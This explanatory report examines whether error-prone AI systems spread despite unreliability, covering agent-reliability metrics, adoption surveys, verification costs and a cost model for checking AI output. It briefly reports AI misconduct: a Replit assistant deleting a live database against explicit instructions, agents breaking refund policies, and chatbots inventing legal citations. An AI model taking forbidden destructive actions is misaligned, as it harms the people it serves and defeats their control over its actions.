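# Do unreliable AI systems still spread widely, and what risks does partial reliability create?

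## What does it mean to say that unreliability limits the adoption of AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots and coding assistants can do many tasks that used to need a trained person, but they sometimes make mistakes. A common argument is that these mistakes will keep AI from spreading far through the economy, because firms, hospitals and governments will not hand over important work until the errors stop. Critics answer that people already use AI heavily despite its mistakes. The two sides often mean different things by "use", "spread" and "reliable", so these terms need defining first.

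*Capability* is what a system can do at least some of the time. *Reliability* is how consistently, predictably and safely it does what it is capable of. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with an airline's customer-service agent. (An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as changing a booking or paying out money, as well as producing text.) A customer asks for a refund on an order. Over five attempts with the same question and policy, the agent approves the refund three times and refuses it twice. The agent can handle refunds, but two customers in identical positions may get opposite answers, and the airline cannot predict who will get which. Such a system is *partially reliable*, meaning that it is right often enough that people rely on it but wrong often enough to cause harm.

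Two more terms come from *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. *Adoption* is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a technology. *Diffusion* is the wider process by which adoption grows across a society, and it may require changes to organisations, norms and laws. A doctor who starts asking a chatbot questions has adopted it. Diffusion has gone much further once hospitals reorganise their wards around such tools and regulators rewrite the rules for them. Narayanan and Kapoor place two stages before these, invention, which produces new AI methods, and innovation, which produces products built on those methods. A breakthrough at one stage does not automatically lead to progress at the next.

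### Four dimensions of reliability

Engineers have long defined reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a set period under set conditions. This definition assumes that people agree on what counts as failure, that the mix of demands on the system is known, and that the conditions it will meet have fixed limits. Rabanser and colleagues point out that none of these assumptions holds for AI agents. An agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, it may encounter any web page or instruction, and the software around it keeps changing. The researchers therefore identified concerns that recur across aviation, nuclear power, car-making and other safety-critical industries, and turned them into twelve measures under four headings.

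An agent is consistent if it behaves the same way each time it does the same task. An inconsistent agent may produce different outcomes, as with the refund. It may also take different steps, as when a coding agent edits the same files in a different order each time, which makes its work harder to audit. Resource use can vary too. In one of the paper's illustrations, a data-analysis agent uses 3 tool calls on one run and 47 on an identical request.

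Robustness is an agent's ability to cope with changed conditions, such as a search tool timing out or a database switching to another date format. A robust agent also treats "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" as the same request.

Predictability means that an agent warns its user when it is likely to be wrong. It can do this by attaching a confidence level to its work, which the researchers assess for calibration and discrimination. A well-calibrated agent is right on about 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. An agent with good discrimination reports higher confidence on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task, and succeeds on 70% of them, has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so its user knows that 30% of the outputs are wrong but not which ones.

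In this study, safety means only how often an agent breaks the rules of its job and how much damage follows. Two file-management agents may both succeed on 80% of tasks, but one occasionally misnames a folder while the other permanently deletes documents. The researchers keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging a rare catastrophe with many harmless runs would hide it.

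### Scoring consistency

Of the twelve measures, outcome consistency lies closest to the everyday complaint that AI works one day and fails the next. The researchers run each task several times and record *p*, the share of runs that succeed. The agent's score is the mean, over all tasks, of

(2*p* − 1)²

The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at 0.25 when *p* is 0.5. Dividing the variance by that peak and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2*p* − 1)². The score is 0 at *p* = 0.5, where the outcome is as unpredictable as a coin toss, and 1 at *p* = 1. At *p* = 0.9 it is 0.8 squared, or 0.64, so one failure in ten runs lowers the score by more than a third. The refund agent, at *p* = 0.6, scores 0.04.

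An agent that fails a task every time also scores 1 for consistency. Comparing two agents with the same 60% accuracy shows why this makes sense. The first always solves the same six tasks out of ten and always fails the other four, so its consistency is 1. The second has a 60% chance of solving each of the ten, so its consistency is 0.04. A firm can give the first agent the six tasks it solves and leave the other four to staff, but it can't divide the work this way with the second. The researchers also use this distinction to answer the objection that reliability is just capability under another name. A system with 100% accuracy would be perfectly consistent, but two systems with the same lower accuracy can differ a great deal in how safely people can use them.

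### What the Princeton study found

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions for a general assistant, which require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench (tau-bench) simulates customer service, where the model must change a database and follow company policies. Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team used only the other 26.

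Each agent did each task five times. The team then reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, and changed data formats. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and another language model checked the record of the run for broken rules.

Accuracy climbed steadily over the two years of releases, but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. The clearest improvements were in calibration and rule-following. Many older models reported high confidence on tasks they had failed, whereas recent ones, particularly Anthropic's Claude models, report confidence closer to their actual success rates. The newest models also break the customer-service rules far less often, although wrong charges and refunds remain the most common violation. Most models now recover well from failed tools and reformatted data, but rewording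 the instructions still lowers the accuracy of several.

Consistency changed little by comparison. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task and so vary more from run to run. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but stagnated or worsened on GAIA, so on open-ended work the agents' confidence helped users identify wrong answers little more than before.

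The team's public scoreboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, puts outcome consistency between 0.55 and 0.87 across the 15 agents. (Early accounts of the study gave lower figures because the first version of the formula, since corrected, gave zero to any task without a unanimous result.) The least accurate agent, which solves 16.7% of tasks, scores 0.80, mostly because it fails consistently. The scores also allow a milder reading than "hardly any progress", since the four most accurate agents all score between 0.81 and 0.87, while ten of the other eleven score between 0.55 and 0.73. Part of this gap is arithmetic, because an agent that nearly always succeeds is necessarily consistent, but whoever deploys the agent still gets the steadier behaviour.

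Other features of the design could make the agents look more or less reliable than they are. With only five runs, an agent with a true success rate of one half will sometimes pass or fail all five by luck, and its expected score is 0.2 instead of 0. The researchers also switched off deliberate randomness in the models' output where they could, which may make the agents look steadier than they are in ordinary use. However, they tried only one software framework per benchmark, and a better one might have produced steadier agents. Reliability also varies with the task. Princeton's *Agent* page for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lists an overall consistency of 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other, so a single reliability figure for a model means little unless the task is specified.

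### How many nines?

In *New Paper*, a newsletter post about the first version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that how an agent fails still matters even if it gets 99% of its work right. They say accuracy in high-stakes autonomous work would have to reach three to five "nines" (99.9% to 99.999%) before unpredictable errors stopped mattering.

A "nine" is a digit 9 in the success rate, so 90% is one nine, 99% is two, 99.9% is three and 99.999% is five. Each extra nine divides the number of failures by ten. A system that handles 1,000 cases a day would fail 100 times a day at one nine, once a day at three, and about once every hundred days at five. According to the post, aviation aims for one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

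The authors expect each additional nine of reliability to be about as hard to achieve as the last, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on track to reach the threshold. They acknowledge that a straight line through their own data would bring agents to full reliability in about three years, but they think a straight line is the wrong model. That view is a forecast, and their sample stops at May 2026. The threshold is also a judgement, because they do not derive it from the consequences of any particular failure, and the right number is surely lower for a refund desk than for a power plant.

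They don't set this requirement when a person reviews the output before it takes effect, an arrangement called a *human in the loop*. They think an agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be a good assistant but still be unacceptable on its own. In their view, human review allowed coding assistants to become widely adopted despite their faults. So the researchers who have measured unreliability most closely claim that it should stop people from letting AI do serious work unsupervised, not that it stops people from using AI.

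### The case for slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor build a broader argument on the same distinction. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, even if the technology improves quickly. They begin with work where errors are dangerous.

Narayanan and Kapoor's first evidence is a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting what will happen to them, such as who will reoffend, who will make an insurance claim, or which child is at risk of abuse. These tools have multiplied, but most use simple statistical methods that are decades old, and Narayanan and Kapoor found none that used modern AI methods. They think safety is a major reason. The more complex a model is, the harder it is to foresee in testing everything that could go wrong in use. For example, the software company Epic sold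 hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that did far worse on their wards than in Epic's own tests. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which supervises medical devices, and laws such as the European Union's AI Act also enforce caution.

The second step is that AI systems learn more slowly when their mistakes can do harm. A program can teach itself chess by playing millions of games against itself, because losing a game harms no one. Developers of self-driving cars can expand real-world trials only as fast as safety allows, which limits how quickly the cars improve. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a recurring "capability-reliability gap" between what a system can do in a demonstration and what people can depend on it to do. They see a weaker version of the problem in travel booking and customer service, where errors are less serious but still too serious for an agent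 to learn freely by trial and error.

The list of 50 is good evidence about institutions that formally choose a tool and answer for its decisions, but much weaker evidence about individuals. It also doesn't distinguish delays caused by fear of errors from delays with other causes. For example, a court may keep an old regression model because judges can understand it, or because nobody has the budget to replace it.

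### The reply: people are using it anyway

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious adopters, when the most aggressive ones will set the pace of adoption. The paper comes from the AI Futures Project, which is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress is extremely fast.

Because chatbots are so general, and people can talk to them much as they would to an assistant, workers start using them in their existing work without anyone's approval and often against company policy. A doctor who wants a chatbot's opinion on a treatment plan can simply ask, whereas a hospital that wants a sepsis predictor needs meetings, a decision from its medical director, millions of dollars, specialists to connect the system and training for its doctors. The reply cites surveys in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions,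 62% of programmers used AI to help them code, and AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

The reply also gives an example of a conspicuous failure that did little to put users off. After an untested update, the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. Its owners briefly took it down and then restored it, and according to the reply, millions of people went on asking it factual questions. Lawyers likewise kept using chatbots after colleagues had to admit publicly that they had cited cases that did not exist.

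The survey figures are weaker evidence than they look. As one reader of the reply pointed out, the 76% came from a sample of physicians who already used language models for general purposes. It describes how those physicians use the models, so it can't be used to estimate how many physicians use them at all.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued more generally in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that deployment is different from diffusion. They wrote that a company can put a new feature in front of hundreds of millions of people overnight, but what counts is how many use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on a given day. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but this included software for transcribing dictated notes. In 2024,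 about 12% said they had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

These numbers are old for such a fast-moving technology, and the share of doctors who consult a chatbot may well have grown since. The more lasting disagreement is over how to describe what those doctors are doing. The AI Futures Project sees a doctor who asks a chatbot to look for dangers in a treatment plan as using AI more deeply than a hospital that buys a sepsis score. Narayanan and Kapoor regard the same act as sensible and fairly safe, because the doctor already has a plan, the chatbot may point out something missing, and even an unreliable system is useful for catching errors. On their description, the doctor has adopted AI without handing it the decision. The two accounts can both be true, and neither covers how carefully the doctor weighs the chatbot's suggestions.

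### Three claims in one

The statement that unreliability limits adoption can therefore mean at least three things, and evidence against one of them may leave the others standing.

The strongest version of the claim is that people will not use a system that makes mistakes. Counting users tests this directly, and the spread of coding assistants is already evidence against it. Narayanan and Kapoor do not make the claim in this strong form, so a survey showing that most programmers use AI does not refute them.

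A second version of the claim is that unreliability prevents *unsupervised* use. Testing it requires evidence of whether organisations let a system's output take effect without review, and how much is at stake when they do, more than how many people use it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to discourage such use. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on their essay, quotes their prediction that "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." It also raises the counter-argument that start-ups, lightly regulated countries or companies that ignore the rules, as Uber ignored taxi laws, might adopt unsupervised AI first and outcompete more careful rivals.

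Some organisations have used AI systems without supervision before they were reliable. Rabanser and colleagues cite a New York City chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice, and an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. Such cases show that unreliability doesn't always prevent unsupervised use, but not how common that use is. Supervision is also a matter of degree. An employee who clicks "approve" without reading is only nominally supervising the system, and a count of approval steps would not distinguish this from careful review.

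On the third version, unreliability reduces the *value* of use. People adopt the system but spend part of the time it saves on checking its output (the *verification cost*), and they still miss some errors. This can be true even if the first two claims are false. Anthropic's study of more than 80,000 people, which Rabanser and colleagues cite, fits this version well, because people raised unreliability, including the burden of checking, more often than any other concern about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also note that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Reduced value could explain such light use, but so could habit and unfamiliarity. Testing this version therefore requires comparing the time and money people save with what they lose to checking and to the errors they miss.

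It also matters to whom the system is valuable. A company can profit from a chatbot whose wrong answers cost its customers money, and it then has good reason to keep the chatbot running even if customers lose more than the company gains.

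## How widely are error-prone AI systems used today?

About a quarter of American businesses used AI in October 2026, by the official count. Other US figures from the same year are much higher, with 43% of workers and more than half of the firms in one large sample of business customers using it. People have adopted AI even though it still makes mistakes. In most of these figures, however, a firm that drafts advertisements with a chatbot counts the same as one that lets an agent issue refunds.

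### Firms, workers and hours

For its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the US Census Bureau asks about 200,000 businesses every two weeks whether they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. The share that said yes rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running table of the answers by the consultancy Kent Applied. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share between 17% and 20% from December to early May, so most of the growth came after early May.

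Large firms use AI much more than small ones. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged six successive surveys and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, against 23.3% of those with one to four. In October 2026, an executive order led the Census Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" in its question with "Super Intelligence". The new wording seems to have made little difference, since 24.2% of firms said yes in the first survey that used it and 25.0% in the second.

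In the European Union, 20% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier, according to Eurostat figures in the Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). In the United Kingdom, about 35% of firms that size used AI in June 2026, nearly three times the share in September 2023, according to the Office for National Statistics.

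Surveys of individuals tend to give higher figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), reports that in November 2025 about 41% of the US workforce used generative AI (which produces text, images or code) at work, and about half the population used it outside work. ONS cites research by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that puts the share of US workers using it at 43% in early 2026.

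Most workers who use AI use it lightly. Only 12% of US workers had used generative AI daily in the week before a November 2025 survey. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, about 4% of a 40-hour week.

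Firms also confine AI to a narrow range of work. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed answers to extra questions that the Census Bureau asked firms between November 2025 and February 2026. They found that 57% of firms that used AI did so in three business functions or fewer, most often sales and marketing. Production, distribution and purchasing were among the least common. Of the firms whose workers used generative AI, 85% said workers used it for writing or editing, and about half said they used it to find information. People can usually read such output before they act on it. About 10% of US firms using AI said it had replaced a task that employees used to do, and Bonney and colleagues found that 71% of firms reporting this had replaced only a small number of tasks.

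These surveys are strong evidence that people will use a system that makes mistakes, but much weaker evidence about whether they will use one unsupervised, because none of the surveys records whether anyone reviews the output.

### Why the figures differ

The table compares five US estimates from around the end of 2025, when the surveys overlapped.

| What the survey measured | How it counted | Share | Source |
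|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI (Census Bureau) | Each firm counts once | 18% | Allen |
| Firms using AI (Census Bureau) | Each firm counts in proportion to its staff | 32% | Bonney and colleagues |
| Workers using generative AI at work | Each worker counts once | 41% | Allen |
| Firms using language models, according to executives | Each firm counts in proportion to its staff | 54% | Allen |
| Firms using any AI, according to executives | Each firm counts in proportion to its staff | 78% | Allen |

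Much of the spread in estimates comes from how the researchers weight firms. Companies with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of US firms but employ 56.2% of the workforce. If all of them used AI and no smaller firm did, adoption would be 0.9% in a simple count of firms and 56.2% in a count weighted by employment. The weighted count also includes every employee of a firm that uses AI anywhere, so a bank with 50,000 staff and a single AI tool in its fraud department adds all 50,000. Allen therefore treats the executives' figure as an upper bound on how many workers have access to AI at work.

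Weighting can't explain the whole gap. It raises the Census figure from 18% to 32%, still 46 points short of the 78% that executives reported. Allen suggests several other causes. The executives' survey includes far more large firms. Census respondents may think a question about business use refers to something more substantial than an employee's occasional query, and about one in ten say they don't know whether their firm uses AI. Executives may feel pressure to say their firms use AI. The Census survey also has a weakness, since only about 10% of the firms approached for the extra AI questions replied.

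The wording of a survey question can greatly affect the reported rate of AI use. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services". When it broadened the question to any business function, the reported rate in manufacturing more than doubled, rising by 7.5 percentage points. If the two series are combined, part of the apparent growth comes from the change in wording.

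Some widely quoted figures describe narrower groups than they appear to. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reported that more than half of "all businesses" paid for AI in September 2026. That figure matches an index from the business-spending platform Ramp, but the index covers only firms in Ramp's own transaction data. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) gives the index figure as 55.9% and points out that it misses free tools but includes subscriptions that staff rarely open. It makes a similar point about a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI. More than a third of those respondents worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

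Figures for workers are more useful than figures for firms in judging whether mistakes put people off AI, because a worker can often start using a chatbot without a budget or a contract. The Census data show signs of this. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that 22.6% of US firms said employees used AI for work tasks, while 17.9% said they used it in a business function. The difference may partly reflect the periods covered, which were six months for the question about employees and only two weeks for the other.

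### Use and trust

Programmers' use of AI has risen while their trust in its accuracy has fallen, which suggests that trust is not driving the increase. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed more than 49,000 of them for *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025). The share using AI tools or planning to use them rose from 76% to 84% in a year. Over the same period, the share who trusted the accuracy of the output fell from 43% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*. The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises* (2025) reported that active distrust rose from 31% to 46%.

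The survey can't show why. Regular users may have seen more errors, or the tools may have reached more sceptical programmers. Coding tools have also improved greatly since 2025, so trust may have changed. But the survey still suggests that people don't have to trust a system's accuracy before they will use it.

*What 81,000 people want from AI*, the study mentioned earlier, covers many occupations. Anthropic invited everyone with an account on its chatbot, Claude, to be interviewed by Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part in December 2025. When asked how AI could develop in ways that went against what they valued, people most often raised unreliability (26.7%), followed by jobs and the economy (22.3%) and loss of human autonomy (21.9%). People raised 2.3 concerns on average, so unreliability was not necessarily the main worry of those who mentioned it.

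Anthropic also searched each full interview for benefits and harms. In these interviews, 37% of people complained that AI's unreliability got in the way of good decisions, while 22% valued its help in making them. Anthropic compared a benefit with a harm in five areas, and this was the only one where more people mentioned the harm. Of those who complained, 79% had experienced the problem themselves. Nearly half of all the lawyers interviewed had experienced it, but lawyers also reported the highest rate of actual benefit to their decisions.

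The study included only active Claude users, so it can't show how many people gave up on AI because of its errors. It does show that many people keep using AI after experiencing its errors. It also supports the claim that unreliability makes AI less valuable to its users. Half of the respondents mentioned saving time as a benefit, but 18% worried that the gain was an illusion, partly because of the time they spent checking.

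### Doctors and lawyers

Medical and legal professionals have used unreliable general-purpose chatbots, even though mistakes in their work can be serious and rules restrict the tools they may use.

*Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (Petersson, Irgang and colleagues, 2026) analysed written answers from 357 Swedish physicians, collected between December 2023 and January 2024. The researchers had asked how AI had changed the physicians' work. Unexpectedly, physicians described using tools that no hospital had bought or approved, mainly ChatGPT on personal accounts and private devices, a practice known as "shadow AI". European Union law requires software intended for diagnosis or treatment to pass a formal assessment first, and ChatGPT had not done so.

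Some of the physicians asked the chatbot for a second opinion, as they would a colleague. One entered a patient's history, examination findings and test results, with identifying details removed, and received a list of possible diagnoses. Others asked about rare conditions or symptoms they found hard to interpret. One used ChatGPT to turn complex radiology reports into letters that patients could understand. Physicians said the tools made up for gaps in the hospitals' systems and reduced their workload.

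The study included only physicians who already used AI, so it can't show how common this was. But it is good evidence that individuals may adopt a system even when their institution has not. It is less clear how well anyone supervised the chatbot, and a hospital can't supervise a tool it doesn't know its staff are using. The physician who asked for possible diagnoses still had to choose one, but an error in a letter would reach a patient who might be unable to notice it.

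Chatbots sometimes invent court decisions, with plausible names and reference numbers, and lawyers have cited these in court filings, leaving a public record of the mistakes. The best-known early example is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in June 2023. The case received worldwide publicity, so it should have been an effective warning.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. By November 2025 it held more than 500 cases, most of them from that year. In July 2025, a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case over invented citations, reasoning that fines and public embarrassment were evidently not enough to deter others.

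Sanctions did not stop people from filing false citations produced by AI. It is harder to tell whether they made such filings less frequent, because the database includes only the cases that someone caught. The total rose, but more filings were being written with AI, and judges and opposing lawyers had learned to look for false citations. A lawyer in 2025 might therefore have been less likely to file one than a lawyer in 2023. Many of the people in the database were representing themselves and may never have heard of the earlier fines.

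These cases suggest that visible errors and personal penalties will not stop people from using AI. They also show that a formal requirement for human review guarantees little. Lawyers take responsibility for the contents of the filings they sign, so each of the lawyers' filings nominally had a human reviewer.

### Why some firms stay away

Most firms still don't use AI. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the Census Bureau asked businesses that did not plan to use AI in the next six months, about 56% of all US firms, to explain why. Smith's *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses* reports the state's results, which closely track the national ones. About 63% of these firms said AI did not apply to their business. About 22% cited a lack of knowledge, about 22% cited privacy or security concerns, and 7% cited cost.

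According to the North Carolina Department of Commerce, only 13% of the state's firms with no plans to use AI said the technology was not mature enough. This is the published reason closest to unreliability. Firms with no plans to use AI made up 56% of the state's total, so about 7% of all firms in the state were avoiding it at least partly because they thought it immature. British firms gave similar answers. In the UK government's *AI Adoption Research*, the most common barriers were the lack of an identified need and limited skills.

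Unreliability therefore seems to be a minor reason for not using AI at all. The true share is probably somewhat higher than 7%, because a builder who tried a chatbot, got a wrong answer about safety rules and gave up might well tick "not applicable". The question also leaves out firms that use AI but keep it away from important work because of its errors, and these firms are counted as adopters in the statistics.

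### Pilots and withdrawals

Errors have a more visible effect when firms try to use AI for more than helping individual workers. *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally and colleagues, 2025), a report from a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), found that about 40% of the organisations studied had deployed general-purpose chatbots. Of the same organisations, 60% had considered a system built for a specific business task, 20% had piloted one and only 5% had put one into full operation.

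News coverage turned this into the claim that 95% of AI pilots fail, which the evidence does not support. The sample was small and not representative, and many organisations in the 95% had never run a pilot. Unreliability was not the only obstacle either. Managers complained about the quality of the output, but also about staff who were unwilling to change and tools that did not learn from feedback. In June 2025, the research firm Gartner forecast that companies would cancel more than 40% of their AI agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value and inadequate risk controls.

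Some companies have withdrawn systems after customers saw them fail. McDonald's tested automated order-taking at more than 100 American drive-throughs. Customers posted videos of absurd orders, and the company ended the test in 2024. Apple suspended AI summaries of news alerts in January 2025. One had attributed to the BBC a false report that Luigi Mangione, accused of killing an American insurance executive, had shot himself. Commonwealth Bank of Australia planned to cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an automated voice system, but reversed the plan in August 2025 because it had misjudged how much work would remain for staff.

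These cases support the claim that unreliability limits unsupervised use. In the first two, the output reached the public without an employee checking it, and the companies stopped allowing this, at least for a time. But McDonald's said it still expected to use automated ordering in future, and Apple later brought its news summaries back with a warning that they could be wrong. Reported cases are a poor guide to how often errors lead to withdrawal, because some errors are much easier to notice than others. Customers can film a wrong order, but few people outside a company would notice if an automated system were misjudging insurance claims.

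### How much work can agents do alone?

Firms may keep agents out of unsupervised work because the agents can't do it well enough. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., October 2025) measures that ability directly. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. Each agent received the same instructions and files as the freelancer. Human judges then decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

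The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Many failures were obvious, such as missing parts, files that would not open, or plainly amateur work. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%. Its previous model, Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

This rise of more than sixteenfold in 13 months changes how to interpret the older evidence. When firms abandoned pilots in 2025, or called the technology immature the following winter, agents could complete almost none of these projects. Limited capability could explain much of that caution, even if unpredictable errors played no special role. Now that agents complete 41.3% of the projects, unpredictability matters more. It might be reasonable for a client to try an agent first, but someone would have to check every result because nearly six in ten would still fall short.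 The overall score doesn't show whether an agent succeeds consistently enough for clients to know which projects to give it.

### Algorithm aversion

People may also reject a system that would do better than they do. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied this in *Algorithm Aversion*. In several of their experiments, the task was to predict how well business-school students would perform, using information from their applications. Some participants first watched a statistical model make forecasts, some made their own, some did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether a bonus would depend on the model's next forecasts or on a person's.

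The model was more accurate than the people but far from perfect. Participants who had watched it make forecasts, and therefore seen its errors, were much less likely to choose it than those who had not. This was true even of people who had seen the model outperform them. The researchers concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. In this case, errors did reduce use, and participants lost money as a result.

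The same researchers found a way around the problem in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). Participants predicted students' scores on a mathematics test and could use a model they knew was imperfect. Some had to choose between accepting its forecasts unchanged and relying entirely on their own, while others could adjust the model's forecasts if they chose it. Those who could make adjustments were far more willing to use the model. The size of the permitted adjustments made little difference, and many people chose the model even when they could change its forecasts by no more than two percentile points.

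Chatbots and coding assistants offer much more control than that, since a user can rewrite or discard anything they produce. This may help explain why programmers keep using tools they distrust. The participants in 2015 had to accept or reject the model's forecasts whole, whereas a programmer can keep the good parts of an answer. An agent that sends the email or issues the refund itself is closer to the 2015 experiment, so a few visible errors may discourage its use more.

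In the 2018 study, letting people change a forecast by two percentile points was enough to gain their acceptance, but a change that small can't correct a forecast that is wrong by twenty. People may therefore accept an unreliable system because they feel in control of it, even when they can't correct its serious errors.

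## When does it pay to use a system that makes mistakes?

In May 2025, Narayanan proposed that an AI system that makes errors is still helpful at work if a person can verify its output faster than they could do the work themselves. Someone looking for a laptop with a particular weight, screen size and price might search for an hour, but could check a chatbot's suggestion in a minute. A lawyer gains much less from a machine translation of a contract, because checking it properly means reading both versions line by line. Narayanan added that errors matter little in some uses, such as asking for ideas or for criticism of a draft.

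The rule works well when the staff notice every error. In practice, a firm also has to consider how often the system is right, how many of its errors the staff miss, and what each missed error costs.

### The cost of a checked task

Suppose a firm has many similar tasks. An employee can do each one by hand at a cost of *h*, or an AI system can do it at a cost of *a* and the employee can check the result at a cost of *c*. The system is right with probability *p*. When it is wrong, the employee notices with probability *d* (the *detection rate*) and redoes the task by hand. Each error the employee misses (a *residual error*) causes a loss of *L*. Assume for now that the employee makes no mistakes when working by hand and never rejects a correct answer.

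Every task then costs *a* + *c*. A share 1 − *p* of the tasks also goes wrong, and each of these adds *h* if the employee catches the error or *L* if not. The average cost per task is

*a* + *c* + (1 − *p*)[*dh* + (1 − *d*)*L*]

and the firm saves money with AI whenever this is less than *h*.

An AI system that is wrong almost three times out of four can be worth using, provided that checking its work is cheap and catches every error. For example, a task might cost $60 by hand, $1 by AI and $14 to check. If an employee redoes the task by hand whenever the AI gets it wrong, the average cost is $15 + $60(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the AI gets it right. This is below $60 as long as *p* is above 25%.

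An AI system is much harder to justify when the person checking it misses some of its errors. Suppose the system is right 80% of the time, the employee catches 70% of its errors, and each missed error costs $500. In 100 tasks, the system makes 20 errors, of which the employee catches 14 and misses 6. The average cost is $53.40 per task, which is $6.60 less than without the AI. If a missed error costs $1,000, the average rises to $83.40 and the firm would do better without the AI. The system and the employee are equally accurate in both cases, so accuracy alone doesn't determine whether a tool is worth using.

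The detection rate matters just as much. With a loss of $500, this system saves money only if the employee catches more than 62.5% of its errors. Employees may not catch that many. *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) describes an experiment in which people checking AI answers on their own caught only 36.7% of the wrong ones. At that rate the average cost would be $82.70. Detection also tends to get worse as errors become rarer, so a firm can't assume that *d* will stay the same when it buys a better system.

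False alarms also add to the cost. If the employee wrongly rejects one correct answer in ten and redoes the task, the firm pays another $4.80 per task on average, which uses up most of the $6.60 saving.

### Allowing for human error

Employees also make mistakes, and leaving these out biases the comparison against AI. If the employee gets a share *e* of tasks wrong and nobody checks the work, doing a task by hand costs *h* + *eL*. This amount replaces *h* in the formula, since the employee may also make a mistake when redoing a task.

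If a mistake loses $1,000 and people make mistakes on 5% of tasks, a task done by hand costs $110 on average, while the AI with checking costs $90.40. The AI was too expensive compared with an employee who never makes mistakes, but here it saves almost $20 per task. The two options cost the same when the human error rate is about 2.7%, so a firm that has never measured its staff's error rate can easily make the wrong decision.

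The adjustment works only if a human mistake and an AI mistake cause the same loss, which may not be true. Colleagues may know which mistakes to expect from a junior accountant and catch them later, but miss an unfamiliar error from a machine. The firm would then need separate values of *L* for human and AI mistakes.

### Why better systems get less checking

A firm can also use the AI's output without checking it, at an average cost of *a* + (1 − *p*)*L*. Checking costs *c* on every task and saves *L* − *h* each time it catches an error, which happens on a share (1 − *p*)*d* of tasks. It therefore pays for itself only while

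*p* < 1 − *c*/[*d*(*L* − *h*)]

With the same figures as before and a loss of $500, checking costs the firm more than it saves once accuracy exceeds about 95.5%. The table shows the cheapest way of working for four sizes of loss, again assuming that the employee makes no errors when working by hand.

| Loss from a missed error | Work by hand if the AI's accuracy is | Use AI and check it | Use AI without checking |
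|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | below 37.5% | 37.5% to 50% | above 50% |
| $500 | below 76.6% | 76.6% to 95.5% | above 95.5% |
| $1,000 | below 86.8% | 86.8% to 97.9% | above 97.9% |
| $5,000 | below 97.1% | 97.1% to 99.6% | above 99.6% |

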